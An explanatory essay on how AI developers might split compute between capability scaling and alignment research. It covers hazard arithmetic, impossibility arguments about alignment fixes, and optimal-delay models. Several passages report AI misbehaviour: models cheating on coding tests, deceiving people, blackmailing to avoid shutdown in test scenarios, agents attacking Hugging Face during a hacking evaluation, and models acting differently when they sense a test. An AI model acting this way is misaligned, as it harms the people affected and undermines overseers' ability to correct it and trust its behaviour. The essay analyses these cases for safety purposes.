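# When AI developers should shift effort from capability scaling to alignment research if a fix may not exist

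## The choice a developer faces

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large models on specialised chips and sell access to them. The industry calls these chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them, "compute". Developers never have as much compute as they could use. Capability scaling means spending compute and labour to make models more capable. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. The two compete for the same chips and many of the same people.

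A developer has to divide scarce resources between capability scaling and alignment research. This would be an ordinary management problem if both reliably produced results, but nobody knows whether alignment research will produce a fix. A fix is a method that makes systems at a given capability level safe enough to build and use. One may be found next year or may not exist, and a fix that works at today's level may fail at the next.

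In the working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes the choice as how to divide compute among three uses. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work (inference). Capability research means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research covers alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Gan's scenario starts with 45 percent of compute for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, though the paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Because the shares must total 100 percent, a developer can raise the safety share only by taking compute from at least one of the other two.

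Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Outsiders know much less about how developers divide such spending. Anthropic began to release figures in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute during one week of July. Safety's share of the company's total compute was smaller, since the 6 percent is a share of research and development compute only.

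Staff counts are rougher. A column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public information. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the number was too low, but none provided a different figure.

### Changing the share, pausing, halting

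A developer can shift from capability research to safety research by changing the share of effort each receives, pausing capability research, or stopping it altogether.

If a developer shifts a larger share of its effort to alignment, capability keeps advancing, though perhaps more slowly. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. A year later, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recounts both and asks who should give up the compute. If customers do, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service. If capability research does, the frontier advances more slowly, so safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability,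 but the world is exposed for longer to the models already in use.

A minimum share of compute for safety research is also hard to enforce, even inside one company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes legal minimums of, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. According to the paper, most research would probably mix safety and capability work, and a regulator probably couldn't tell the two apart. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish what they do with the safety compute, so that a company that used it to build stronger models would be giving the results to its competitors.

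A temporary pause stops capability advances for a set time or until some condition is met. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported a modest example, in which Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The value of a pause depends on where the freed compute goes. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project describes, all of it serves customers and none goes to safety research. Gan also considers a pause in which safety research receives the compute that capability research gives up. IFP, a policy think tank, defines pacing as moving resources out of dangerous automated AI research once it crosses a threshold. It accepts moving them to wider use of existing AI, so a company could follow its advice fully without doing more alignment research than before.

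A full halt has no planned end, but it still needs a definition of what must stop. The forum post *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* lists several possibilities. A halt could freeze each company at its present level, let other companies catch up with the leader but go no further, or forbid progress beyond some dangerous capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both halts and pauses as infeasible and undesirable. But he adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

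The kind of shift a developer should make depends on what it believes about the fix. A pause suits a developer who expects alignment research to succeed given more time, while a halt suits one who doubts it will succeed at all. Much of the disagreement lies between those positions. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but concedes that learning more about alignment risk could tip the balance against particular ways of restraining development.

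### Adding up danger over time

To compare these options, a developer needs a way to total the danger that each one carries. Gan borrows one from economic models of environmental catastrophe. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, and their total over a period is the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe during the period is

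P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718.

If the hazard of catastrophe is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of getting through the year safely is e^(−0.12), or about 0.89, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which slightly overstates the risk because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once.

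Halving every hazard along the way cuts the probability of takeover by less than half, and the shortfall grows with the initial probability. For illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving every hazard would lower that chance to 50 percent, not to 37.5. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for misaligned takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. From 5 percent, halving every hazard leaves about 2.5 percent. The same research success therefore lowers the risk by 25 percentage points on one developer's estimate and 2.5 on another's, so the two can agree entirely about the research and still disagree about what to sacrifice for it.

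### Why slowing down can add danger

State hazard is the part of the hazard that builds up the longer a developer stays at one capability level. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so with each month of use. Step hazard increases with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model creates a system whose properties nobody yet knows.

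The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction on a larger scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates his version with asteroid strikes, a standing danger that accumulates while humanity remains vulnerable, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI, a one-time danger. On this view, waiting seems to add little risk if the standing dangers are small. Bostrom judged them small compared with the danger from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to the book. Gan places both kinds of hazard within AI development, where the risk added by waiting depends on how dangerous the current model is.

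A developer that slows down reaches the same capabilities later, so state hazard has more time to build up. In Gan's model, step hazard is the same at any speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, its successor takes six months to develop, and the step to the successor adds 0.06. The cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, which again gives an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. If development takes twelve months instead and the developer learns nothing in the extra time, the state part doubles to 0.12, the step part stays at 0.06, and the probability rises to about 16 percent. A pause also adds state hazard, and it only postpones the step hazard.

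Gan's accounting assumes that step hazard depends only on how far the frontier moves. A rushed step may seem more dangerous than a careful one, but the accounting can capture much of that difference, because a developer that hurries takes the step with less safety research behind it.

### Safety knowledge, early or late

By this arithmetic, delay is a pure loss unless the developer learns something in the meantime. Safety knowledge consists of the methods that safety research has accumulated for aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them. Gan treats it as a stock that lowers the hazard of the present model and every later one by the same proportion.

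The invented numbers can show what that is worth. Let the developer begin with a six-month pause, at a cost of 0.06 in state hazard, and suppose that the research done in those months halves every hazard afterwards. If only one more model is to come, with its 0.12 of hazard, the pause saves 0.06 and merely breaks even. If two are to come, it saves 0.12, and the overall probability of catastrophe falls from about 21 percent to 16. (Hazards that rise with capability, as Gan assumes they do, would make the saving larger.)

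Not all spending on safety builds lasting knowledge. The monitoring that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* protects models while they operate, and the developer has to keep funding it every month. Research results carry over, but a technique that works on one generation of models may work less well on the next. Gan tests versions of the scenario in which half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises.

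Alignment research done early protects more of what follows, but research done later has better models to study and to work with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies heavily on the advantage of better models. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could neither act coherently as agents nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project makes a related case for slowing down late, because smarter AIs can help with alignment research.

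Gan counters that a developer who waits for better models has no protection from any of the hazards that arise in the meantime, and then has to learn while working with a more dangerous system. The dispute depends on how fast safety research improves as models improve, and on how much of what researchers learn early still applies to later generations of models. There are arguments about both, but no good measurements.

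If no fix can be found, neither timing helps. In the example with two models to come, a six-month pause in which the developer learns nothing raises the probability of catastrophe from about 21 to 26 percent. The developer would then have to choose between advancing without protection and halting at a level whose state hazard people can accept.

### Four unknowns

The decision therefore turns on whether a fix exists, how productive the research is, when dangerous capability arrives, and what rivals do.

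Claims about whether a fix exists are mostly opinion. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, but he runs a company whose business depends on that being true. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how difficult alignment is. Success with present systems would not settle the question, because the fix also has to work for later systems.

Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers later hazard, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it. A short delay provides a lot of protection if productivity is high, but the same protection can take years if it is low. Productivity is separate from whether a fix exists. Research might steadily lower the hazard of today's models even though no method exists for much stronger ones, or a fix might exist but be decades away at the present level of effort.

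The sooner dangerous capabilities arrive, the less research can happen first. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. In the AI Futures Project's example, progress at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group is as unsure of that speed as it is of alignment. A developer who expects dangerous capabilities soon has to work with current models, while one who expects them later can wait for better models but will have waited too long if the capabilities arrive early.

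Rivals limit how long a developer can delay. Its lead is the number of months it can be delayed before a rival overtakes it. OpenAI said its pause in September 2026 hurt it competitively, Business Standard reported. Once a rival is ahead, it takes the remaining steps first, with whatever safety knowledge it has, and the slower developer's research protects those later models only if the rival adopts it.

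## Judging whether an alignment fix can be found

A developer has to decide what would count as a fix before it can estimate the probability that one exists. The most demanding definition is a procedure that could examine any AI system and establish whether it is aligned. A more modest one is a way of building systems of one particular architecture so that they are guaranteed to be safe. The least demanding is a method that makes models at the next capability level safe enough, with no guarantee for the level after that.

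Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "a fix". Mathematicians can prove that a general alignment procedure is impossible without contradicting engineers' steady progress on aligning the next model. But a developer who aligns one model at a time has to succeed again at every capability level. If the developer has a 90 percent chance at each level, given success at the levels before, the chance of getting through five levels is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

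### The safety range and the capability frontier

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simple picture in which a fix has to keep a developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely.

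Developers can keep AI capabilities within the range they can handle safely by extending that range, which Carlsmith calls safety progress, or by holding back the capability frontier, which he calls capability restraint. They also need risk evaluation to tell where the range ends. A fix for the next level of capability extends the range just past the next model. If no method can extend it to superintelligence, restraint can still prevent disaster, an outcome Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure" because people keep control of AI but give up some of its benefits.

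Carlsmith also separates how hard the problem is from how well people respond to it. Nature sets the difficulty, which he calls the problem profile. It includes, for example, which kinds of training make models scheme against their developers. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over the possible profiles:

P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(avoiding failure | profile)

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the alignment problem is extremely hard, but he doesn't think developers should aim only at methods that would work in the worst case. A developer that insists on provable safety may neglect ordinary methods that would have been good enough.

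### Two arguments that no fix exists

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values do not provide a single stable target, that developers could not guarantee alignment even with one, and that aligned models could still harm society. The claim about guarantees bears most directly on whether a fix exists.

Großmann supports it with other researchers' proofs. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large network. For programs that can express any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Monitoring also has limits, as Sarah Ball and colleagues showed by constructing language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training is limited because developers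 can supply only a finite number of examples, and the model has to generalise from them.

All this counts against guarantees that hold across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann grants that the theorems concern worst cases, that developers may solve narrow problems under restricted conditions, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But a model that fails once in a million uses on average still has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once over a million uses. That is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate, but it doesn't show that no method can achieve one.

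Großmann's point about society affects what a developer should count as a fix. In one experiment the paper describes, Shen and colleagues (2026) built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. A method that makes one model safe may therefore not be a fix for many copies working together.

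Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the bolder claim that alignment through machine learning involves a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour. Yao argues that to teach a model to be safe, they would need examples that cover the safety rules in every context, which they could produce only if they could write the rules down. The same reasoning would imply that models cannot learn to recognise cats from examples, since nobody can write down the rules for that either, but they do learn it. Because models generalise imperfectly, the argument gives some reason to doubt perfect safety, which is how Yao states the conclusion, but little reason to doubt that models can be safe enough.

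Yao adds five groups of theorems, assuming that systems can implement any yes-or-no function on a finite set of inputs, that a system is safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as capability grows.

Yao proves that checking a system for perfect safety is coNP-complete by showing how to turn any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true in every case. A fast safety check would therefore also be a fast way to check whether a formula is always true, and nobody knows one. Yao extends the result to systems with a permitted error rate above zero, but only if that rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have, which means no errors are actually permitted.

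Another theorem is that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible network settings, so training will almost never find one. In the proof sketch, Yao argues that a tiny change can move a system across the boundary from safe to unsafe. This makes the boundary thin, but the safe region behind it could still be large. Yao also drew 50,000 simple systems at random and found that 0.372 percent, about 186, had a hazard probability below 1 percent. Safe systems are therefore rare by that looser standard, but they exist. Rarity among random draws is also weak evidence about what training can find, because training finds networks that recognise cats, and those are rare among random networks too.

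Yao also argues that models cannot learn to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster without millions of real-world samples, but developers can also simulate disasters or write examples of them. Yao's remaining two arguments are that the world's safety rules would not fit into any feasible network and that training for capability generally works against safety. Both rest on broadly plausible descriptions of rules and training, but Yao gives no measurements of either.

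Yao concludes that developers can limit capability to what they can verify, accept some unproven risk, or invent methods that make systems safe by construction. Any of these could lead to systems that are safe enough, so Yao's conclusion doesn't rule out a fix.

### From "no general method" to "no safe system"

Many arguments of this kind depend on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial question about what programs do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. If someone had a perfect alignment checker, somebody else could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that AI, so it could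 not be perfect.

The proof establishes that every checker gets some system wrong, but not that any particular system is impossible to check, let alone that every useful system is unsafe. Melo and colleagues also show that a developer can build an infinite family of provably aligned systems by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

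Their simplest example is a filter in which a judge program examines each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee holds only if the model always finishes, so that the judge has an output to examine, and only if someone can write the judge, which may be most of the alignment problem. Their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that the guarantee can also fail when a model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, unless something forces the loop to end.

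Guarantees of this kind reduce usefulness. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. If the rule forbids some action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program, but it cannot clear every safe program. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, and misbehave only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

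The gatekeeper can still admit the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Some operating systems already do this with small programs that extend their core. Pérez-Acle tried the crudest version on every possible system of a very simple kind. It never admitted an unsafe system, but it rejected some safe ones that a cleverer gatekeeper would admit. It admitted only 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three internal states and 47.3 percent of those with five.

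The impossible cases are also rare unless someone looks for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. But programs written to defeat a particular test fooled every gatekeeper that took a shortcut. How much these cases matter for AI therefore depends on whether the system being tested is trying to defeat the test. Yao thinks a highly capable misaligned AI would, because it would search for gaps in whatever rules people set. This is the best reason to take worst-case theorems seriously, but it applies mainly to checking a system that is already capable and misaligned, and less to whether training can prevent a system from becoming so.

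Two other results have the same limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed finite system, a safety question always has a computable answer, though in the worst case the computation is too large to carry out. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws on Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. But it can still be possible to prove that a system will never do one particular thing, even if it is unpredictable in most other respects.

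The theorems rule out a general checker and suggest that a guarantee for one architecture would take a lot of resources, but they have little bearing on whether some method can make the next level of capability safe enough.

### Problems that have yielded to work

Most of the evidence that effort can fix alignment problems comes from the developers themselves. Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he was nervous early in 2025. Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, and the resulting models cheated on coding tests, deceived people and, in test scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down.

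Anthropic measures such behaviour by automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to get the target to misbehave, and a separate model judges the result. Leike reports that, on this measure, the Sonnet 4.5 model of September 2025 was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May of that year, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. One problem was agentic misalignment, in which models act against the people they work for, as in the blackmail cases. A few simple additions to the training data reduced it to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

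The models might only have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic investigated this and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. Still, Anthropic both trained and audited the models, and Leike calls the method very imperfect.

Some researchers conclude that alignment work is nearly done. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that because capabilities have improved smoothly, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected.

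But Greenblatt also expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability, and Leike agrees that researchers are still working on "easy mode", where they can read and understand what models produce. They rely on this when they write training data and check results. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. He hopes human-level AI will take over alignment research while people can still follow it. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But he told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do.

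Success in aligning models may not carry over to new situations, even when their abilities stay about the same. In January 2026 Leike considered OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. That July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Citing an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, Großmann recounts that agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but took part anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

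### Why the evidence is weak in both directions

A claim that a model is safe is a claim that it will never do certain things, and no number of good results can fully establish that. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, therefore calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem. Under a standard statistical rule, *n* independent tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Navaie offers the aviation figure as an analogy, not as a target for AI.

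Even that many tests would help only if they resembled real use and the model didn't behave differently when it detected signs of a test. Outside checks are also scarce. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28 percent.

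Success in aligning today's models would be fairly likely whether or not a fix exists for much stronger ones, so it should raise a developer's confidence in such a fix only slightly. For example, a developer might start out 50 percent confident that a fix for superhuman models exists. It might also think the progress of 2025 had a 90 percent chance of happening if a fix exists and a 60 percent chance if none does. Its confidence should then rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent.

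The lack of a fix for superhuman models so far is just as ambiguous. Researchers would have none yet whether a fix is impossible or would take another twenty years to find. Failure becomes informative only when they have worked hard and long enough that they would probably have found a fix if one existed.

### Published probabilities

Few people have published a probability that a fix exists. Most published figures answer a neighbouring question.

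In *Will the control problem be solved*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance of a solution before the creation of "weak" artificial general intelligence, an early and limited form of general AI. In December 2024, the median estimate from 212 forecasters was 1 percent and the mean was 4.5 percent. The control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*. Because the question only counts solutions found before weak AGI, a forecaster could answer 1 percent and still be nearly certain that a fix exists.

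On another Metaculus question, forecasters predicted what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 would consider the techniques of that time sufficient. In September 2025 the forecast was 40.6 percent, with a range from 21.9 to 54.8. This is a prediction about expert opinion, and the experts could be wrong. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally do not believe current research is on track to solve the problem.

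Named researchers usually estimate the probability of disaster. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, Transformer reported. He assumed no further progress in alignment, which suggests he thinks existing methods are already fairly close to sufficient. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

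Predictions of AI disaster don't convert directly into odds that a fix exists. People may expect disaster because they think no fix exists, that researchers will find one too late, or that companies won't use it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, believes that people can make safe, aligned AI, but he doesn't expect companies to do so without regulation.

### A worked prior

A developer can keep these reasons apart by multiplying three probabilities:

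P(fix in use) = P(exists) × P(found in time | exists) × P(recognised and adopted | found in time)

Suppose the fix is for the first models that could escape human control, and "in time" means before anyone builds them. With invented values of 0.7 for the chance that a fix exists and 0.5 and 0.6 for the other two probabilities, the chance of having a working fix in use is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21. The evidence above would allow a wide range of values for the chance that a fix exists. At 0.3 the result falls to 0.09, and at 0.9 it rises to 0.27.

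The chance that a fix exists belongs to Carlsmith's problem profile, so the developer can learn about it but cannot change it. The chances of finding a fix and adopting it depend on how hard people work and how much time they have. If a shift of effort raised the chance of finding a fix in time from 0.5 to 0.7, the product of these chances would rise from 0.21 to 0.29, a gain of about 8 percentage points. The same shift would gain only about 4 points if the chance that a fix exists were 0.35. The 0.21 figure applies only to a certain amount of research, so a developer deciding whether to do more has to recalculate the product for each plan.

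If researchers discover a method a month before the dangerous models arrive, there is little time to test it. Extra months may therefore improve both the chance that researchers find a real fix and the chance that developers recognise it.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a developer adopts a method that doesn't work. In the original example, the chance that no real fix comes into use is 0.79. If the developer mistakenly adopts a method that doesn't work in a quarter of those cases, it has about a 0.20 chance of adopting a false fix, compared with 0.21 for a real one. A developer that believed it had found a fix would then be right only about half the time.

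## Choosing how long to delay when safety improves steadily

If a fix exists and researchers get closer to it every year, a developer able to build a superintelligent system could launch it now at a high risk of catastrophe or later at a lower one. The simplest models of this choice have a single launch date, a risk that falls steadily until then, and some downside to waiting. Real systems would probably arrive through many smaller releases, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see.

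In these models, research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(−kt)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, t is the delay in years, and k is the rate of safety progress. With p₀ at 50 percent and k at 10 percent a year, the risk falls to about 30 percent after five years and 18 percent after ten. The rate k depends on how much research people do and on safety productivity, which nobody has measured, so all the values below are illustrative.

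### Waiting for humanity's sake

Bostrom (2026), in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists several earlier models of this kind, including a very simple one that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, the developer cares only about the chance that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Waiting is costly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Call the yearly hazard from these other causes *b*. An aligned superintelligence would put an end to it. The chance of a good outcome is then

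W(t) = e^(−bt) × [1 − p(t)]

The first factor is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. A little more waiting raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate kp, but it also exposes the chance already gained, 1 − p, to the hazard b. The best launch date comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

kp = b(1 − p)

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Binder's condition. The developer should wait until the proportional rise in its chance of success, kp/(1 − p), has fallen to the background hazard b. By then the launch risk is

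p* = b/(k + b)

If b is 0.1 percent a year, and p₀ and k are still 50 percent and 10 percent, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years. The chance of a good outcome rises from 50 percent to 95 percent. Most of the remaining 5 percent is the chance that some other catastrophe happens during the wait.

The rule has an odd consequence when k is zero, meaning that research makes no progress. In that case p* is 100 percent, so under the rule the developer should launch at once, however dangerous the system is. A constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity anyway, so even a tiny chance that the system prevents this is worth taking. But this assumes that people can never reduce the hazard themselves.

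### Waiting while people die

Bostrom measures the harm of waiting in lives lost among people alive today. This is a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view also counts future people, whose existence may depend on the choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

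His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

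The option to wait changes the answer a great deal. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × [1 − p(t)]/m₁

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best launch date, a short further delay makes no difference to the total, which requires

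kp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)

The left side contains the fall in launch risk and a small credit for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. The right side is the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for p gives

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

In his Appendix A, Bostrom expresses the same result as a launch date, t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], using r instead of k. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the developer should launch immediately.

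With a 50 percent risk today and progress of 1 percent a year, the developer should launch immediately, because the rule accepts any risk below 69 percent. At 10 percent a year it should wait about 9.5 years, until the risk is 19 percent. At 100 percent a year the wait is about 3 years and the final risk about 2 percent. (A k of 100 percent cuts the risk by about 63 percent each year, since the cuts compound continuously.)

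Bostrom's tables use yearly cuts instead, so the figures differ slightly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent. The formula reproduces all three. For an initial risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years but the formula gives about 31, so that entry looks like a misprint.

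### Slow progress, fast progress

The two rules give very different launch dates. For a starting risk of 50 percent, with b at 0.1 percent a year, they are:

| Safety progress (k) | Delay, counting people alive today | Launch risk | Delay, counting humanity's survival | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% a year | 8.7 years | 32% | 65 years | 2% |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% | 39 years | 1% |
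| 20% a year | 7.7 years | 11% | 23 years | 0.5% |
| 100% a year | 3.0 years | 2% | 6 years | 0.1% |

For people alive today, the best delay is shorter when safety improves very slowly or very quickly. At 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. When progress is very fast, research soon removes most of the risk, so further waiting gains little. The best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is roughly 8 percent a year. Binder's rule has a similar peak, but at only about 0.3 percent a year, because the loss from waiting is so much smaller.

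For a developer deciding how much effort to move to alignment, the launch risks in the table matter more than the delays. If extra research raised k from 5 to 10 percent a year, the best delay for people alive today would hardly change, but the launch risk would fall from 32 to 19 percent. Neither model includes the cost of that research, so a developer can't use either one to decide how much of it to do.

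Bostrom also tests how the best delay changes with his assumptions. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, valuing future years at 3 percent less per year lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Also assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding a mild aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4. The results are much less stable when the risk falls by only 1 percent a year. The same changes then move the best delay from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years.

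The assumption about ageing matters more. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the best delay at a k of 10 percent would be about 20 years. Even an infinite lifespan would shorten the wait by only a few months compared with 1,400 years. Much of the case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence greatly slowing or ending ageing soon after launch.

### Whose interests count

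Almost all of the gap between 9.5 and 39 years comes from a difference in whose interests count. If m₁ were zero, Bostrom's rule would become p* = m₀/(m₀ + k), which is Binder's rule with the death rate in place of the background hazard. For each year of delay, the person-affecting developer loses 2.5 percent of the people it cares about, while the impersonal developer loses only a 0.1 percent chance of humanity's survival, because new people are born as others die.

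Waiting 39 years instead of 9.5 raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from about 80 to 95 percent. But by year 39, about 62 percent of the people now alive would have died, compared with 21 percent by year 9.5. The average life expectancy of people now alive would be about 545 years with the longer wait, compared with about 900 with the shorter one and 700 from launching today at a 50 percent risk.

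The most serious objection to using Bostrom's dates as a guide is that his calculation gives no weight to the future generations who would never live if a launch killed everyone. He acknowledges this, and originally planned to include an impersonal analysis too, but left it for future work that he says may never get done. He also cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk.

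A developer can combine the two views by adding their aims together. If it values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of life for everyone now living, the best delay is about 17 years, with k at 10 percent and the other numbers unchanged. If it values humanity's survival ten times as much as that, the best delay is about 32 years. Even a modest concern for future people therefore lengthens the best delay considerably.

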